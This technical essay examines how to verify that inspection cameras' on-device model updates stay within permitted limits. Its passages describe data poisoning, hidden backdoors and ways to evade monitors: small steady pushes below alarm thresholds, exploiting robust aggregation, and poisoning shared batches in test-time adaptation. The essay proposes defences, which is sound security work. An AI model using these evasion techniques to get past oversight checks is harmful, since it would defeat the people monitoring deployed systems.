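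Even with a high pass mark, the test can also miss a serious fault. If only two of the 100 reference cracks are hairline cracks, a camera could stop detecting hairline cracks and still score 98. The change would be authorised, and the camera would let through parts that later break. A separate pass mark for each type of crack would catch this failure, but only for the types that the test's designers thought to include.

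## Why learning on the device hides tampering

Suppose each camera has written permission to retrain its last layer, and does so every night on photographs from its own production line. By morning, the company has 10,000 model files that nobody has seen before. Most changed only through this permitted retraining, and the company has to find the ones that were tampered with.

### Four ways a deployed model changes

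Liu and colleagues list transfer, federated and continual learning among the methods that let edge models keep up with changing data. For a verifier, the important differences between these methods are which parameters they change and whether the devices end up with the same model.

**Local personalisation** adapts one copy of the model to one user or site. The device usually trains only the last layer or an adapter, on a schedule such as once a night. Its copy then differs from every other copy, and the differences tend to grow.

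**Continual learning** trains a model on data that arrives in a sequence of batches, usually called tasks. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse a common form of it. After task t, the new weights w_t are the w that minimises

L_t(w) + ½‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_H

Here L_t(w) is the model's error on the new data, w_{t−1} is the previous set of weights, and H sets how strongly the method holds each weight near its previous value. The update may change all the weights, though many recent systems freeze a pretrained model and train only one added layer.

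**Test-time adaptation** adjusts a model to the inputs it is receiving, without labels. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes Tent, a widely used method. Tent changes only the parameters that rescale the numbers passing through the network, and can do so after every batch of inputs. It adjusts them to lower the entropy of the model's answers, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i. If the model in a camera gives a 60% probability that a part is cracked and 40% that it is not, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it gives 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits. Tent therefore makes the model more confident, whether or not its answer is right. Another method, CoTTA, changes more of the parameters.

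In **federated learning**, devices train locally and send their updates to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. The usual rule is a weighted average:

θ_new = θ_old + η Σ (nᵢ/n) Δᵢ

Device i computes the update Δᵢ from nᵢ of the round's n photographs, and η sets the step size. If a camera trains on 300 of the 1,000 photographs, its update has a weight of 0.3.

| Kind of change | What usually moves | How often | Do devices diverge? |
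|---|---|---|---|
| Local personalisation | Last layer or adapter | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Continual learning | All weights, or one added layer | After each new set of data | Yes, if each device learns alone |
| Test-time adaptation | Rescaling parameters, sometimes more | As often as every batch | Yes, within minutes |
| Federated learning | All weights, or an agreed part | Every training round | Briefly, then they return to a common version |

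Some systems combine these. In the one Iftee and colleagues studied, each device adapts to its own unlabelled inputs, and a server periodically merges the results.

### Hashes, reference values and thresholds

If 10,000 cameras retrain nightly for the 90 days they are permitted to, they produce up to 900,000 files, and a list of approved hashes for the last layer would be out of date every morning. Each camera could report its new hash to the company, which could then detect any later change to the file. But if the company used that hash as a reference value, it would be trusting the camera about the change it is trying to check.

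Federated learning partly avoids this problem because the server produces one common model per round, which the company can sign like any other release. But each device then influences the whole fleet, whereas a personalised camera that learns something harmful damages only its own line.

Behavioural tests lose precision too. Suppose unadapted cameras give scores within 0.01 of a trusted copy's, and permitted adaptation moves some scores by as much as 0.15. The company has to raise its threshold above 0.15 to avoid flagging cameras that adapted as allowed. An intruder can then lower the score of every cracked part by 0.10 without the test flagging the camera.

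### Genuine code, genuine device, poisoned data

Those problems concern an intruder who edits the weights. An attacker can also alter the model without touching the software, by influencing what the camera learns from.

Suppose the adaptation program takes its labels from a worker who confirms or overrules the camera's judgements. The worker wants substandard parts to pass, so he puts a small ink mark on some cracked parts and labels them "sound". That night, the company's signed program trains on the photographs. If the frozen layers respond to ink marks at all, the last layer learns to associate the mark with sound parts. Only that layer changes, and no weight moves by more than the permitted 5%. The model still finds 98 of the 100 reference cracks because none of the reference parts has an ink mark. The camera's protected hardware then signs an accurate record of the training and the test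 result.

The camera has a backdoor even though the code, the device and the update are genuine. Attestation cannot detect the attack because the software followed the approved procedure.

In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm an attacker could do by controlling the data of a single task, with no access to the model or to any other task. They split a set of 100 kinds of picture into six tasks and applied an ordinary image corruption, such as blur, to the pictures in one of them. With one learning method, final accuracy across all tasks fell from 48.8% to 39.1%, and the model did worse on tasks it had learned before the attack. Another method lost about 1 to 3 percentage points, but its accuracy was only 33.9% without an attack.

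Checking accuracy during training would not reliably have revealed the problem, because in continual learning the operator often sets aside part of the new data for testing. If the new data is poisoned, the test data is poisoned too.

An attacker can also delay the effect of tampering. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes poison that targets a later round of learning instead of the current one. On average, the attack slightly altered fewer than half of the 5,000 pictures in each round. The paper describes adapting existing detectors to such attacks as an open problem.

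### Half a step at a time

A company could monitor the size of each update and raise an alarm when one is unusually large. Suppose untampered updates have size 1 and point in varying directions, and the alarm sounds at size 1.6. An attacker poisons the data so that every update gains 0.5 in one fixed direction.

Even if the honest update and the poison point in the same direction, their combined size is only 1.5, which is too small to trigger the alarm. In a model with thousands of weights, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a typical poisoned update has size √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12.

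The honest parts mostly cancel out. After n steps in random directions, the expected distance from the start is about √n, or 10 after 100 updates. The attacker's parts add up to 0.5 × 100 = 50.

Comparing the model with its signed baseline exposes the attack. If the company sets a second alarm for when the model's total distance from that baseline reaches 15, the poisoned camera triggers it at the 29th update. An unpoisoned camera would take about 225 updates, well beyond the 90 nights its permission lasts.

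The attacker can avoid both alarms by slowing down. If he adds 0.1 a night, he moves the model by 9 in one direction over 90 nights, and the total distance is √(90 + 81), or about 13. Whether a movement of 9 does any harm depends on the model, but he can choose the direction that harms it most.

The company could respond by comparing the directions of the updates. It would add up the first 45 updates, add up the last 45, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two totals. A cosine of 0 means the totals are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way. With 10,000 adjustable weights, an honest camera would score within a few hundredths of 0, while the patient attacker's camera would score about 0.31, high enough to reveal the steady push.

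But legitimate learning can be steady as well. In autumn, less daylight comes through the factory windows each week, so the photographs get darker. If a camera adapts properly, its model will change in roughly the same direction for months, and its cosine could be higher than the attacker's. The calculation can detect a consistent direction of change, but it can't distinguish sabotage from the effects of the season.

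Hu and Duan reach a similar result with a formal model. Their attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts the data in a consistent way. They prove that, in some cases, no method of the form given above can guarantee that the model converges on the right answer, even if each attack is limited in size. They write that such poisoning becomes "statistically indistinguishable from legitimate task shifts". A setting of H that held back the attack would also hold back the learning. The proof covers only methods that restrain weights in this way, and it does not show that every slow attack succeeds.

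They also found that when they poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, a check that compares each update with the one before it caught all ten, both for a large pretrained model with one trainable layer and for a smaller network trained from scratch. The pretrained model's accuracy stayed fairly stable under attack, so monitoring accuracy alone would have missed it. The check flags an update when its score is far above the recent average, then discards that update and the previous one. A small malicious change in every update would raise the average too, so the check is much better suited to detecting occasional large attacks than a patient attacker's small, steady ones.

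### Data drift and adversarial drift

Data drift is a change in the data a model receives. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. For a camera, a replaced lamp would cause abrupt drift, a slowly clouding lens would cause incremental drift, and the seasons would cause recurring drift. Researchers also separate *virtual* drift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, from *real* drift, in which the right answer changes. Darker photographs are an example of virtual drift, and a customer tightening its definition of a crack would cause real drift.

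*Adversarial drift* is a change that someone causes to harm the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) pointed out that most drift detectors did not account for an adversary. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) proposed a first taxonomy of poisoning attacks on data streams and noted that an attacker can inject poison during a genuine drift. In the factory, an attacker could do this in autumn, when the data drifts anyway.

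The two kinds of drift have different causes, but the cause may not be visible in the images. A blurred photograph, for example, could result from sabotage or a dirty lens. Pawlak and colleagues created their poisoned images using corruptions, including blur, from a standard set that other researchers use to imitate natural changes.

Ordinary detectors react to some poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested EDDM, which tracks the spacing between a model's errors, on models for networks of connected devices. For one model, EDDM raised no alarms on clean data, 15 when 40% of the training labels were flipped, and 10 when all of them were. For the same type of model trained to resist attacks, it raised 9 alarms with 40% flipped and none with all flipped. Perhaps the model had learned the flipped labels consistently, which would have left few errors for EDDM to track.

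An alarm from EDDM is also weak evidence that anything has changed. *What Changed?* (2026) compared detectors on artificial data streams, some of which never changed. EDDM raised false alarms on the unchanging streams at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley, another common detector, avoided false alarms only at a threshold that missed every change in one stream. A third detector, ADWIN, missed 60% of the changes in that stream. With settings chosen to eliminate false alarms on unchanging data, the detectors that track errors still responded to purely virtual drift as if the model needed retraining.

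The paper's own monitor, which reports the type of drift, made no mistakes in ten runs on each of these streams. Knowing the type helps in deciding whether to retrain. But no attacker tried to deceive the monitor in these streams, and separating real from virtual drift would not identify one, because the worker's ink marks and the customer's stricter definition of a crack both change the relation between picture and label.

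Missing or late labels also make tampering harder to detect. A factory may not learn that a camera passed a cracked part until the part breaks months later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns risk decisions such as fraud detection, notes that detectors without labels cannot detect that the right answers have changed if the inputs look the same. Detectors with labels become unreliable when the labels arrive late and an attacker has changed what the model learns in the meantime.

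### Attacks through unlabelled inputs

With test-time adaptation, an attacker doesn't need a dishonest worker, because the model learns from whatever it is shown. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, studied a shared service that processes several users' pictures in one batch. The attacker submits his own pictures and cannot see or change anyone else's. He has a copy of the original model but does not know which adaptation method the service uses.

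The attack works in four steps:

1. On his own copy, the attacker makes slight changes to his pictures, moving no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 255.
2. He searches for changes that will make the model give a chosen wrong label to pictures with a trigger, such as a small patch, while leaving its other answers nearly the same.
3. His pictures enter the service in the same batch as a victim's picture that has the trigger.
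4. The service adapts to the whole batch, and the adapted model mislabels the victim's picture.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack on three collections of artificially degraded pictures, with two kinds of trigger and five adaptation methods. It succeeded on 67–97% of the marked pictures, compared with less than 4% without it.

Older attacks made the target label conspicuously common, but this attack kept the overall mix of labels close to normal. On one dataset, the KL divergence from the mix without an attack (0 means identical) was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for older attacks. A monitor might instead use the spread of the model's confidence and its consistency on slightly altered copies of a picture, since both changed more than under one of the weaker attacks. However, an operator would find it hard to judge these changes because it has no unattacked copy of the same stream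 for comparison.

One existing defence, discarding pictures that produce low-confidence predictions, did not help because the attacker's pictures produced even higher confidence than ordinary ones. Another, a more robust way of computing batch statistics, left the attack's success rate at about 80%. A third, averaging the weights over time, cut the rate to about 13%, but it rose to 41% when the attacker prepared the pictures with random blurring, cropping and flipping.

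This attack requires the attacker's pictures and the victim's to share a batch. If a factory gateway pools photographs from twenty cameras, someone who controls one camera's image feed could influence the judgements on parts that pass under the other nineteen. A camera that adapts to one photograph at a time would not be exposed in the same way.

Iftee and colleagues simulated ten devices that adapt in this way and also share their updates. Five were malicious and poisoned half the pictures in each of their batches. On a collection with 100 kinds of picture, the attack lowered the five honest devices' accuracy from 68.13% to 55.15%. When devices adapted without sharing, it lowered their accuracy only from 68.59% to 67.18%, so nearly all the damage came through the shared model. On an easier collection with ten kinds, sharing lowered the honest devices' accuracy by about 3 points.

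Half the devices is a large share, and an attacker would need 5,000 of the company's cameras to match it. The attack did more damage with small batches, which edge devices with little memory tend to use. Accuracy on the harder collection was 63.47% with 200 pictures in a batch and 47.01% with ten.

### When the unusual device is honest

Servers that combine updates often try to exclude malicious ones. Most classic methods assume that honest updates resemble one another, but this assumption fails when devices train on different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the example of hospitals whose scans reflect their local patients.

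Krum, a rule from 2017, selects the update that is closest to its neighbours. For n devices, of which up to f may be malicious, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. Suppose seven cameras take part and one may be malicious, so that Krum counts four neighbours. For simplicity, each update consists of two numbers:

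- Three cameras inspect steel parts and send (1, 0).
- Three inspect brass parts and send (3, 0).
- The attacker sends (2, 0.5).

A steel camera is at distance 0 from the two other steel cameras. Its squared distance is 1.25 to the attacker and 4 to the nearest brass camera, so its total is 5.25. Each brass camera has the same total. The attacker's squared distance to each honest camera is 1.25, so its total is 4 × 1.25 = 5. Krum selects the attacker's update because it has the lowest total, and discards all six honest ones. The selected update includes a movement of 0.5 in a direction that no honest camera took.

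Other defences reject the unusual camera's update instead. If only one of the seven cameras inspected brass, a rule that removed the update farthest from the rest would remove that camera's update, even though the common model might have the most to learn from it. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often classify honest devices as malicious, especially when attackers with different aims are active at once. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), varied data makes malicious updates "increasingly indistinguishable from honest updates".

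Some systems keep outliers but limit their influence, for instance by shortening any update that exceeds a length limit. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that two such methods can give biased results and fail when the devices' data differ strongly and many updates are outliers. Shortening long updates also does not affect a push of 0.5 that stays below the limit.

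One response is to treat all odd updates the same way, whether they come from malicious poisoning or from honest differences, such as those between two hospitals' scanners. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) takes this approach. This can protect the accuracy of the common model, but it excludes the hospital with the different scanner, and nobody learns whether there was an attack.

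A server can judge updates by their effect instead of their similarity. *FedGreed* (2025) ranks updates by how well the resulting models perform and tests this with up to 80% malicious devices and very uneven data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) reports significant improvements from giving the server its own small synthetic dataset and combining updates with a kind of median. The inspection company could judge updates using trusted photographs of steel and brass parts, so that an honest brass camera would no longer look suspicious merely for being different. A third metal missing from the trusted set would still cause trouble, and so would an ink mark.

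### How far monitoring can go

An attacker who wants to remain hidden has to satisfy several checks at once. His updates must be small, and the model must stay near its baseline, pass the reference test and give answers that look ordinary. Each requirement limits what he can do, and experiments confirm that hiding can make an attack much less effective. When Nguyen and Nguyen simply added a penalty for conspicuous behaviour to their attack, its success rate fell from 87% to 38%. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) also finds a trade-off between damage and concealment, in models that predict how a robot's surroundings will respond. In malware detection, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) finds that some attacks that fool the classifier work poorly against a separate drift detector.

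Natural drift also has causes that people can check. If dimmer daylight is responsible, the models on other cameras along the same windows should have drifted in a similar direction, and a light meter should confirm that the light has dimmed. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) argues for methods that identify which variable has changed, such as season or location. The company could also keep a frozen copy of version 8.1 on each line and compare its answers with those of the adapted model. Hardware measurements might help too. Kuchida's master's thesis, *Edge Intelligence on Command* (2025), found in a feasibility study on a Raspberry Pi that training on poisoned data raised the device's temperature and processor use.

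This is a good case for monitoring against crude attacks, but a weaker one against an attacker who knows about the checks. Nguyen and Nguyen later refined their attack to put success ahead of concealment, and its success rate rose to 91% while the mix of labels stayed near normal. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested models that predict a number instead of a label. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences left the model less accurate than no defence.

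Detectors that look for sudden changes can miss an attacker who works gradually. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) identifies a malicious device by abrupt spikes in the errors it reports, which such an attacker would not produce. More sensitive detectors raise more false alarms, and *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that a standard correction for false alarms often made detectors miss real drift. The detector that Pawlak and colleagues built for poisoned tasks caught 80% of one type of attack and 60% of another. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%, because 92% of the test tasks were clean.

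Comparing the models on neighbouring cameras can raise false alarms and miss tampering. A new lamp above one camera can change that camera's model alone, without any tampering. If a saboteur marks parts before they reach the line, the models on all of the line's cameras change together, so none stands out.

Monitoring can still limit how far and how fast a model moves, and it can identify cameras for the company to investigate. Since the weights may not reveal the cause, the company should keep the photographs and labels that each camera learned from. At 500 kilobytes each, 1,000 photographs a night take up 45 gigabytes over 90 days, which a factory gateway can store. Someone who found forty cracked parts among them, all with an ink mark and the label "sound", would understand what had happened. That person would probably still miss poison hidden in slight changes of brightness.

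## Proving that an update kept to its rules

A camera that retrains its last layer overnight could give the company two kinds of evidence. The first shows that the new weights differ from version 8.1 only in a permitted way, and the second shows that a stated training procedure produced them. Only the second kind can expose an intruder whose change to the weights stays within what is permitted.

If the company can read the camera's weights, it can check the difference by subtracting one file from the other. It needs cryptography only when someone wants to keep the weights secret. For example, a customer might train the company's detector further on photographs of an unreleased product and refuse to share the new weights, because they can reveal something about the training data. The company would still want to know that the customer changed only what the licence allows.

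### Proving the difference without revealing the weights

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose proofs for this situation. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the original weights W₀, and the customer publishes one to the new weights W*. A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of numbers without revealing them, so its maker can't swap the numbers later. The customer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about the committed numbers is true but reveals nothing else about them. For each matrix of weights, the statement limits the difference Δ = W* − W₀ in one of three ways:

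- **Size:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** Δ is the sum of at most r simple patterns, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row.
- **Number of changes:** at most k weights differ.

The rank limit suits low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train large models with fewer resources. LoRA freezes the original matrix and learns only the columns and rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, a rank-8 update takes 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the whole matrix.

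As an example of the rank check, suppose the limit is rank 1 and the customer's change is a matrix Δ, the product of the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 4). The rows of Δ are (3, 4) and (6, 8).

1. The two committed weight matrices also define polynomials, with the weights as coefficients. Subtracting one from the other gives P(X, Y) = 3 + 4Y + 6X + 8XY.
2. The customer turns the column into f(X) = 1 + 2X and the row into g(Y) = 3 + 4Y, and commits to both. Because Δ has rank 1, P equals f × g.
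3. The verifier picks a random point, such as X = 5 and Y = 7.
4. The customer reveals the values at that point and proves that they match the commitments. Here f × g = 11 × 31 = 341, and P = 3 + 28 + 30 + 280 = 341, so the update passes.

If the customer had changed the 8 to a 9, P would be 376 and the check would fail. A different f and g would probably fail too, because the altered matrix has rank 2 and no product f × g can equal P everywhere. The product could equal P at a few points, but the customer must commit to f and g before learning which point the verifier will pick. The real protocol draws each coordinate from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers. For matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the chance that f × g equals P at the chosen point is below 2⁻²⁴³.

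The customer uses a similar method to prove that the update stayed within the limit on the number of changes. The customer commits to a list of at most k changes. The verifier then assigns a random multiplier to every weight, and the customer proves that the weighted total for W* minus the weighted total for W₀ equals the weighted total for the list. If any change were missing from the list, the two sides would almost certainly differ.

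Shang and colleagues tested their system on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, after training it with rank-8 LoRA. The 1.7-megabyte proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. When they tightened the limit to rank 4, the check rejected all 48 of the matrices that LoRA had changed. These times are only a rough guide, because the prototype is a Python program that simulates the polynomial commitments.

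The proof keeps the weights secret but saves no bandwidth over sending the rank-8 adapter, which contains only about 590,000 numbers, or 1.2 megabytes at 16 bits each. The paper instead compares the proof with the 216 megabytes needed to send every weight's change.

The rank equation has to hold exactly, but software that adds an adapter to the original weights usually rounds the result. The rounding errors can give the difference between the updated and original weights full rank even though the customer followed the rules. Keeping the adapter in a separate file avoids this.

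### The size check accepts updates that are too large

The size check measures the change along 40 random directions. For each direction, the verifier gives every weight a random sign, +1 or −1. The customer multiplies each weight's change by its sign and adds up the results to get a number z. If the change has size s and is spread over many weights, z behaves like a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The verifier accepts the update if all 40 values lie between −τ and τ, where

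τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

Here m is the number of directions and δ is the error the verifier tolerates. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, ln(16,000) is 9.68 and τ is 4.40ε.

An update 1.5 times the permitted size can fail only if one of its values is more than 4.40/1.5 = 2.93 standard deviations from zero. The chance of that is about 0.34% for one direction. For 40 directions, the chance that at least one value crosses the threshold is

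1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

The check should therefore accept about 87% of such updates. Shang and colleagues report the opposite, with 498 of 500 rejected, or 99.6%.

A lower threshold in the prototype wouldn't easily explain the gap. To reject 99.6% of these updates, the threshold would have to be about 2.28ε. The check would then reject about 16% of permitted updates of size 0.8ε, the size used in the paper's speed tests, but the paper reports no false alarms in 500 trials. With the threshold as stated, an update has to be about 2.9 times the limit before the check rejects it 99.5% of the time.

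A change to a single weight is even harder to catch. Every z then equals that change or its negative, so someone could alter one weight by 4.3ε and pass every time.

The mistake is in the proof that the check works. Showing that the check catches oversized updates requires a lower limit on the chance that z is large. The proof uses an upper limit on that chance, taken from a theorem, as if it were a lower limit. But the upper limit would still hold if z were never large.

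The design could probably be repaired if the verifier set a limit on the average of z², which estimates s², instead of on each value separately. With 100 directions, and a limit that wrongly rejects 0.5% of updates exactly at the permitted size, the check would catch about 99.9% of updates 1.5 times too large. It would also catch the single altered weight. The customer would have to prove a statement about a sum of squares, which would take some extra computation.

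Until someone makes such a repair, the GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks. The size check covered the model's 24 feedforward matrices, which hold nearly half its parameters, and accounted for 1.6 of the proof's 1.7 megabytes. The paper also reports that layers outside the LoRA adapter changed by 0.3 to 2.9, under a limit of 3.0. LoRA normally leaves such layers frozen, so any change there would need an explanation.

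The paper also proves that, for changes without a convenient structure, the length of a proof must grow in proportion to the number of parameters. This applies only to proofs that even a cheat with unlimited computing power couldn't forge. Most practical systems rely on the cheat's computing power being limited. One of them, Groth16, is included in the paper's comparison. Its proof of the size limit is 192 bytes long for every matrix tested, but takes about 11 hours to produce for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights.

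Shang and colleagues stress that even a flawless proof of an update's structure would not show that the update is harmless. A backdoor can have low rank or involve few weights. For the inspection cameras, a rank limit might not restrict anything. If the last layer turns 2,000 intermediate numbers into scores for five labels, it is a matrix with five rows, so no change to it can have a rank above 5. A rank limit of 8 would therefore let an intruder replace the entire layer.

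### Records of a training run

Evidence about the procedure is often a record that someone else can replay. In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings for the steps in between. A verifier repeats some of those steps and checks that the resulting weights are nearly the same. The method was meant to prevent someone who had only the finished model from inventing a plausible history with much less work than training takes.

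The verifier has to tolerate small differences because different chips round differently. Later researchers exploited this tolerance to forge histories that passed, for example by adjusting the training examples until a fake step came out right, or by making the steps so small that the tolerance covered them. The records also take up a lot of storage, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider it impractical to save so many copies of a large model.

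Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, replace the replay with a zero-knowledge proof of every step. Before training, the trainer commits to the starting weights, the data and a manifest of settings. Each proof then shows that the examples came from the committed data and that the new weights follow from the old ones by the stated rule. In its simplest form, the rule is

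θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

where ∇L shows how the model's error changes with each weight, and η sets the step size. Each proof also includes hashes of the weights before and after, so a missing or extra step breaks the chain. The system finally merges all the proofs into one.

For LoRA adapters of rank 8 and 16, Akgül and colleagues report that proving one step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The merged proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in less than 0.2 seconds. Proving 1,000 steps one after another would take between 4.7 and 8.7 hours, which is a long time for a camera that has to update every night.

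### Checking only some of the steps

Replaying a sample of the run takes much less computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. AFTune divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. During training, the provider hashes the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the hashes to the client. Afterwards, the client chooses some of the blocks, and a TEE on the provider's premises recomputes them. The provider must commit to every block before it knows which ones the client will choose.

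AFTune added 11–28% to the training time for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. The provider also had to store 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

Sampling is more likely to catch a provider that cheats on more blocks. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are improper and the client checks ten, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of finding at least one. If only one block is improper, the chance is 1%.

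Liu and Sharma record a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replay about 1% of the steps during training. Their system makes each fingerprint by projecting the weights onto a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. They tested it on language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, where training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

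Replaying a random 1% of the training steps works well against someone who needs many improper steps, such as a researcher who secretly trains on the test questions. If 300 steps are improper, the chance of replaying none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But an intruder who edits the weights in a single step has a 99% chance of escaping the replay.

The result also depends on the program that selects and replays the steps. This program runs on the trainer's own machine, and its practical version relies on obfuscation, which makes the code hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't defeat the obfuscation. This is risky for a camera that an intruder can take home and study, so the company would do better to run the program inside the camera's TEE.

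A verifier can also use their record to check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data. If the cameras kept a similar record with a hash of each photograph, the company could find every camera whose model was trained on a photograph later found to be poisoned.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the training

If the whole training run takes place in protected hardware, nobody needs to replay it. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a server with an Intel processor that can isolate a whole virtual machine and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip with similar protection. The server measures the original model, the data, the settings and the finished model, and signs the measurements together.

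Large data sets don't fit in protected memory, so an attacker could alter an example on the disk after the server has measured it. The server therefore hashes each example as it reads it. Because training reads examples in random order, an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. The server instead multiplies the hashes together and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. Each hash also covers the example's position in the data set, so an attacker can't swap one example for another unnoticed.

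Fine-tuning language models with up to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.27% longer with the measurements than without them on the same protected server. This comparison leaves out the slowdown from the protection itself, and the test used data-centre hardware.

SLAPP, a design by Rattanavipanon and Nunes, is much closer to what the cameras need. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, it runs on small Arm processors with TrustZone and lets a verifier confirm that a device used its data correctly and updated its model as specified. It extends proof of execution to results that the device keeps between runs. The cameras would need this because they collect photographs all day and train on them at night.

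| Approach | What the verifier has to trust | Reported cost | Largest model reported | Could a camera use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Cryptography, once someone repairs the size check | 6.2 minutes for one GPT-2 proof | 124 million parameters | Perhaps, but the company can read the weights anyway |
| Akgül and colleagues | Cryptography and the source of the data | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Language models with small adapters | Too slow for nightly training at this cost |
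| Jin and colleagues | A TEE and a good choice of samples | 11–28% more training time on the largest model, and hundreds of gigabytes | 14 billion parameters | Not as built, though a gateway could replay a small layer |
| Liu and Sharma | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters | Perhaps, with the program in a TEE |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel's and Nvidia's hardware | Up to 2.27% more time, not counting the protection | 8 billion parameters for fine-tuning | No, it needs a server |

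The figures come from different models and machines, so they don't show which approach would be most efficient for the same job. Most are also for large language models, and a camera that trains only the last layer of its model has far less to prove.

### A design for the cameras

The company can make the problem much smaller by deciding in advance what may change. In the design below, nearly all of the model stays fixed, and the company checks the rest in full.

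**A frozen, signed base.** Every camera keeps its approved file of version 8.1 unchanged, and its TEE checks the file's hash. The camera stores what it learns in a separate adapter for the last layer. The adapter holds 10,000 numbers at four bytes each, which makes it 40 kilobytes, about 0.2% of a 20-megabyte model. The adapters from all 10,000 cameras total 400 megabytes a night, so the company can collect and read them all.

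Before using the adapter, the runtime caps the change to each weight at 5%. It measures the change from version 8.1 rather than from last night's adapter, so many small changes can't add up to a large one.

Because only the last layer changes, the company can calculate the worst effect any permitted adapter could have on the model's result for a given photograph. For example, a simple detector might add up a positive or negative contribution from each weight and reject a part if the total score is above zero. If the positive contributions add up to 10 and the negative ones to 8, the score is 2. Changing every weight by 5% in the most harmful direction lowers the score by 0.05 × (10 + 8) = 0.9, so the camera still rejects the part with any permitted adapter. If the contributions are 10 and 9.5, the score is 0.5 and could fall by 0.975, so a permitted adapter could make the camera accept the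 part.

The company can run this calculation on all its reference cracks before it lets any camera adapt. If too many could flip, the company can lower the limit from 5% to 2%, though the cameras would then adapt less well to their own lines.

After each training session, the TEE signs a record containing hashes of the old and new adapters, the photographs and the labels, along with the permission number and the test result. Each record also includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove a record from the middle of the history unnoticed.

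The factory gateway then repeats the training for every camera, because sampling 1% of them each night would give the company only a 60% chance of checking a particular camera at least once in 90 nights. This is practical because the frozen layers need to process each photograph only once. For 20 cameras with 1,000 photographs each, a gateway that handles three photographs a second would finish this step in just under two hours. Training the small last layer on the frozen layers' outputs takes little extra time.

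**A fixed test set.** Each camera tests its new adapter on a signed set of photographs and keeps the old adapter if the new one fails. An intruder on the camera could study that set, so head office should test the adapters again on photographs that never leave the building. Because the adapters share a base, head office can compute the frozen layers' output for these photographs once per chip type and reuse it for every adapter. Testing 10,000 adapters on 1,000 photographs then takes about 100 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a minute.

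The company first runs a trial in which 50 cameras on different production lines adapt while version 8.1 still makes the actual decisions. People examine the parts for which the adapted model's result differs from version 8.1's. If adaptation works badly on 5% of lines, 50 randomly chosen lines have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of including at least one of them.

**Expiry and return to the baseline.** An adapter stops working after 30 or 90 days unless the company renews it. The camera then goes back to version 8.1 and keeps inspecting, so a missed renewal at a remote plant does much less damage than if the key to the whole model had expired. The camera must also delete its stored training photographs, or it could relearn the same poisoned behavior the next night. Expiry needs the same trustworthy clock and counters as rollback protection.

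Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a fleet of cameras, and experiments would be needed to choose figures such as 5%, 50 cameras or 90 days. The main advantage of the combination is that it relies almost entirely on simple comparisons. The company would need zero-knowledge proofs only for customers who refuse to show it their adapters.

### Attacks that remain

The worker who marks cracked parts with ink and labels them "sound" would still get past most of these checks. Repeating the training on the gateway would not expose him, because the same photographs would produce the same adapter. Head office's secret test photographs would help only if some showed ink marks.

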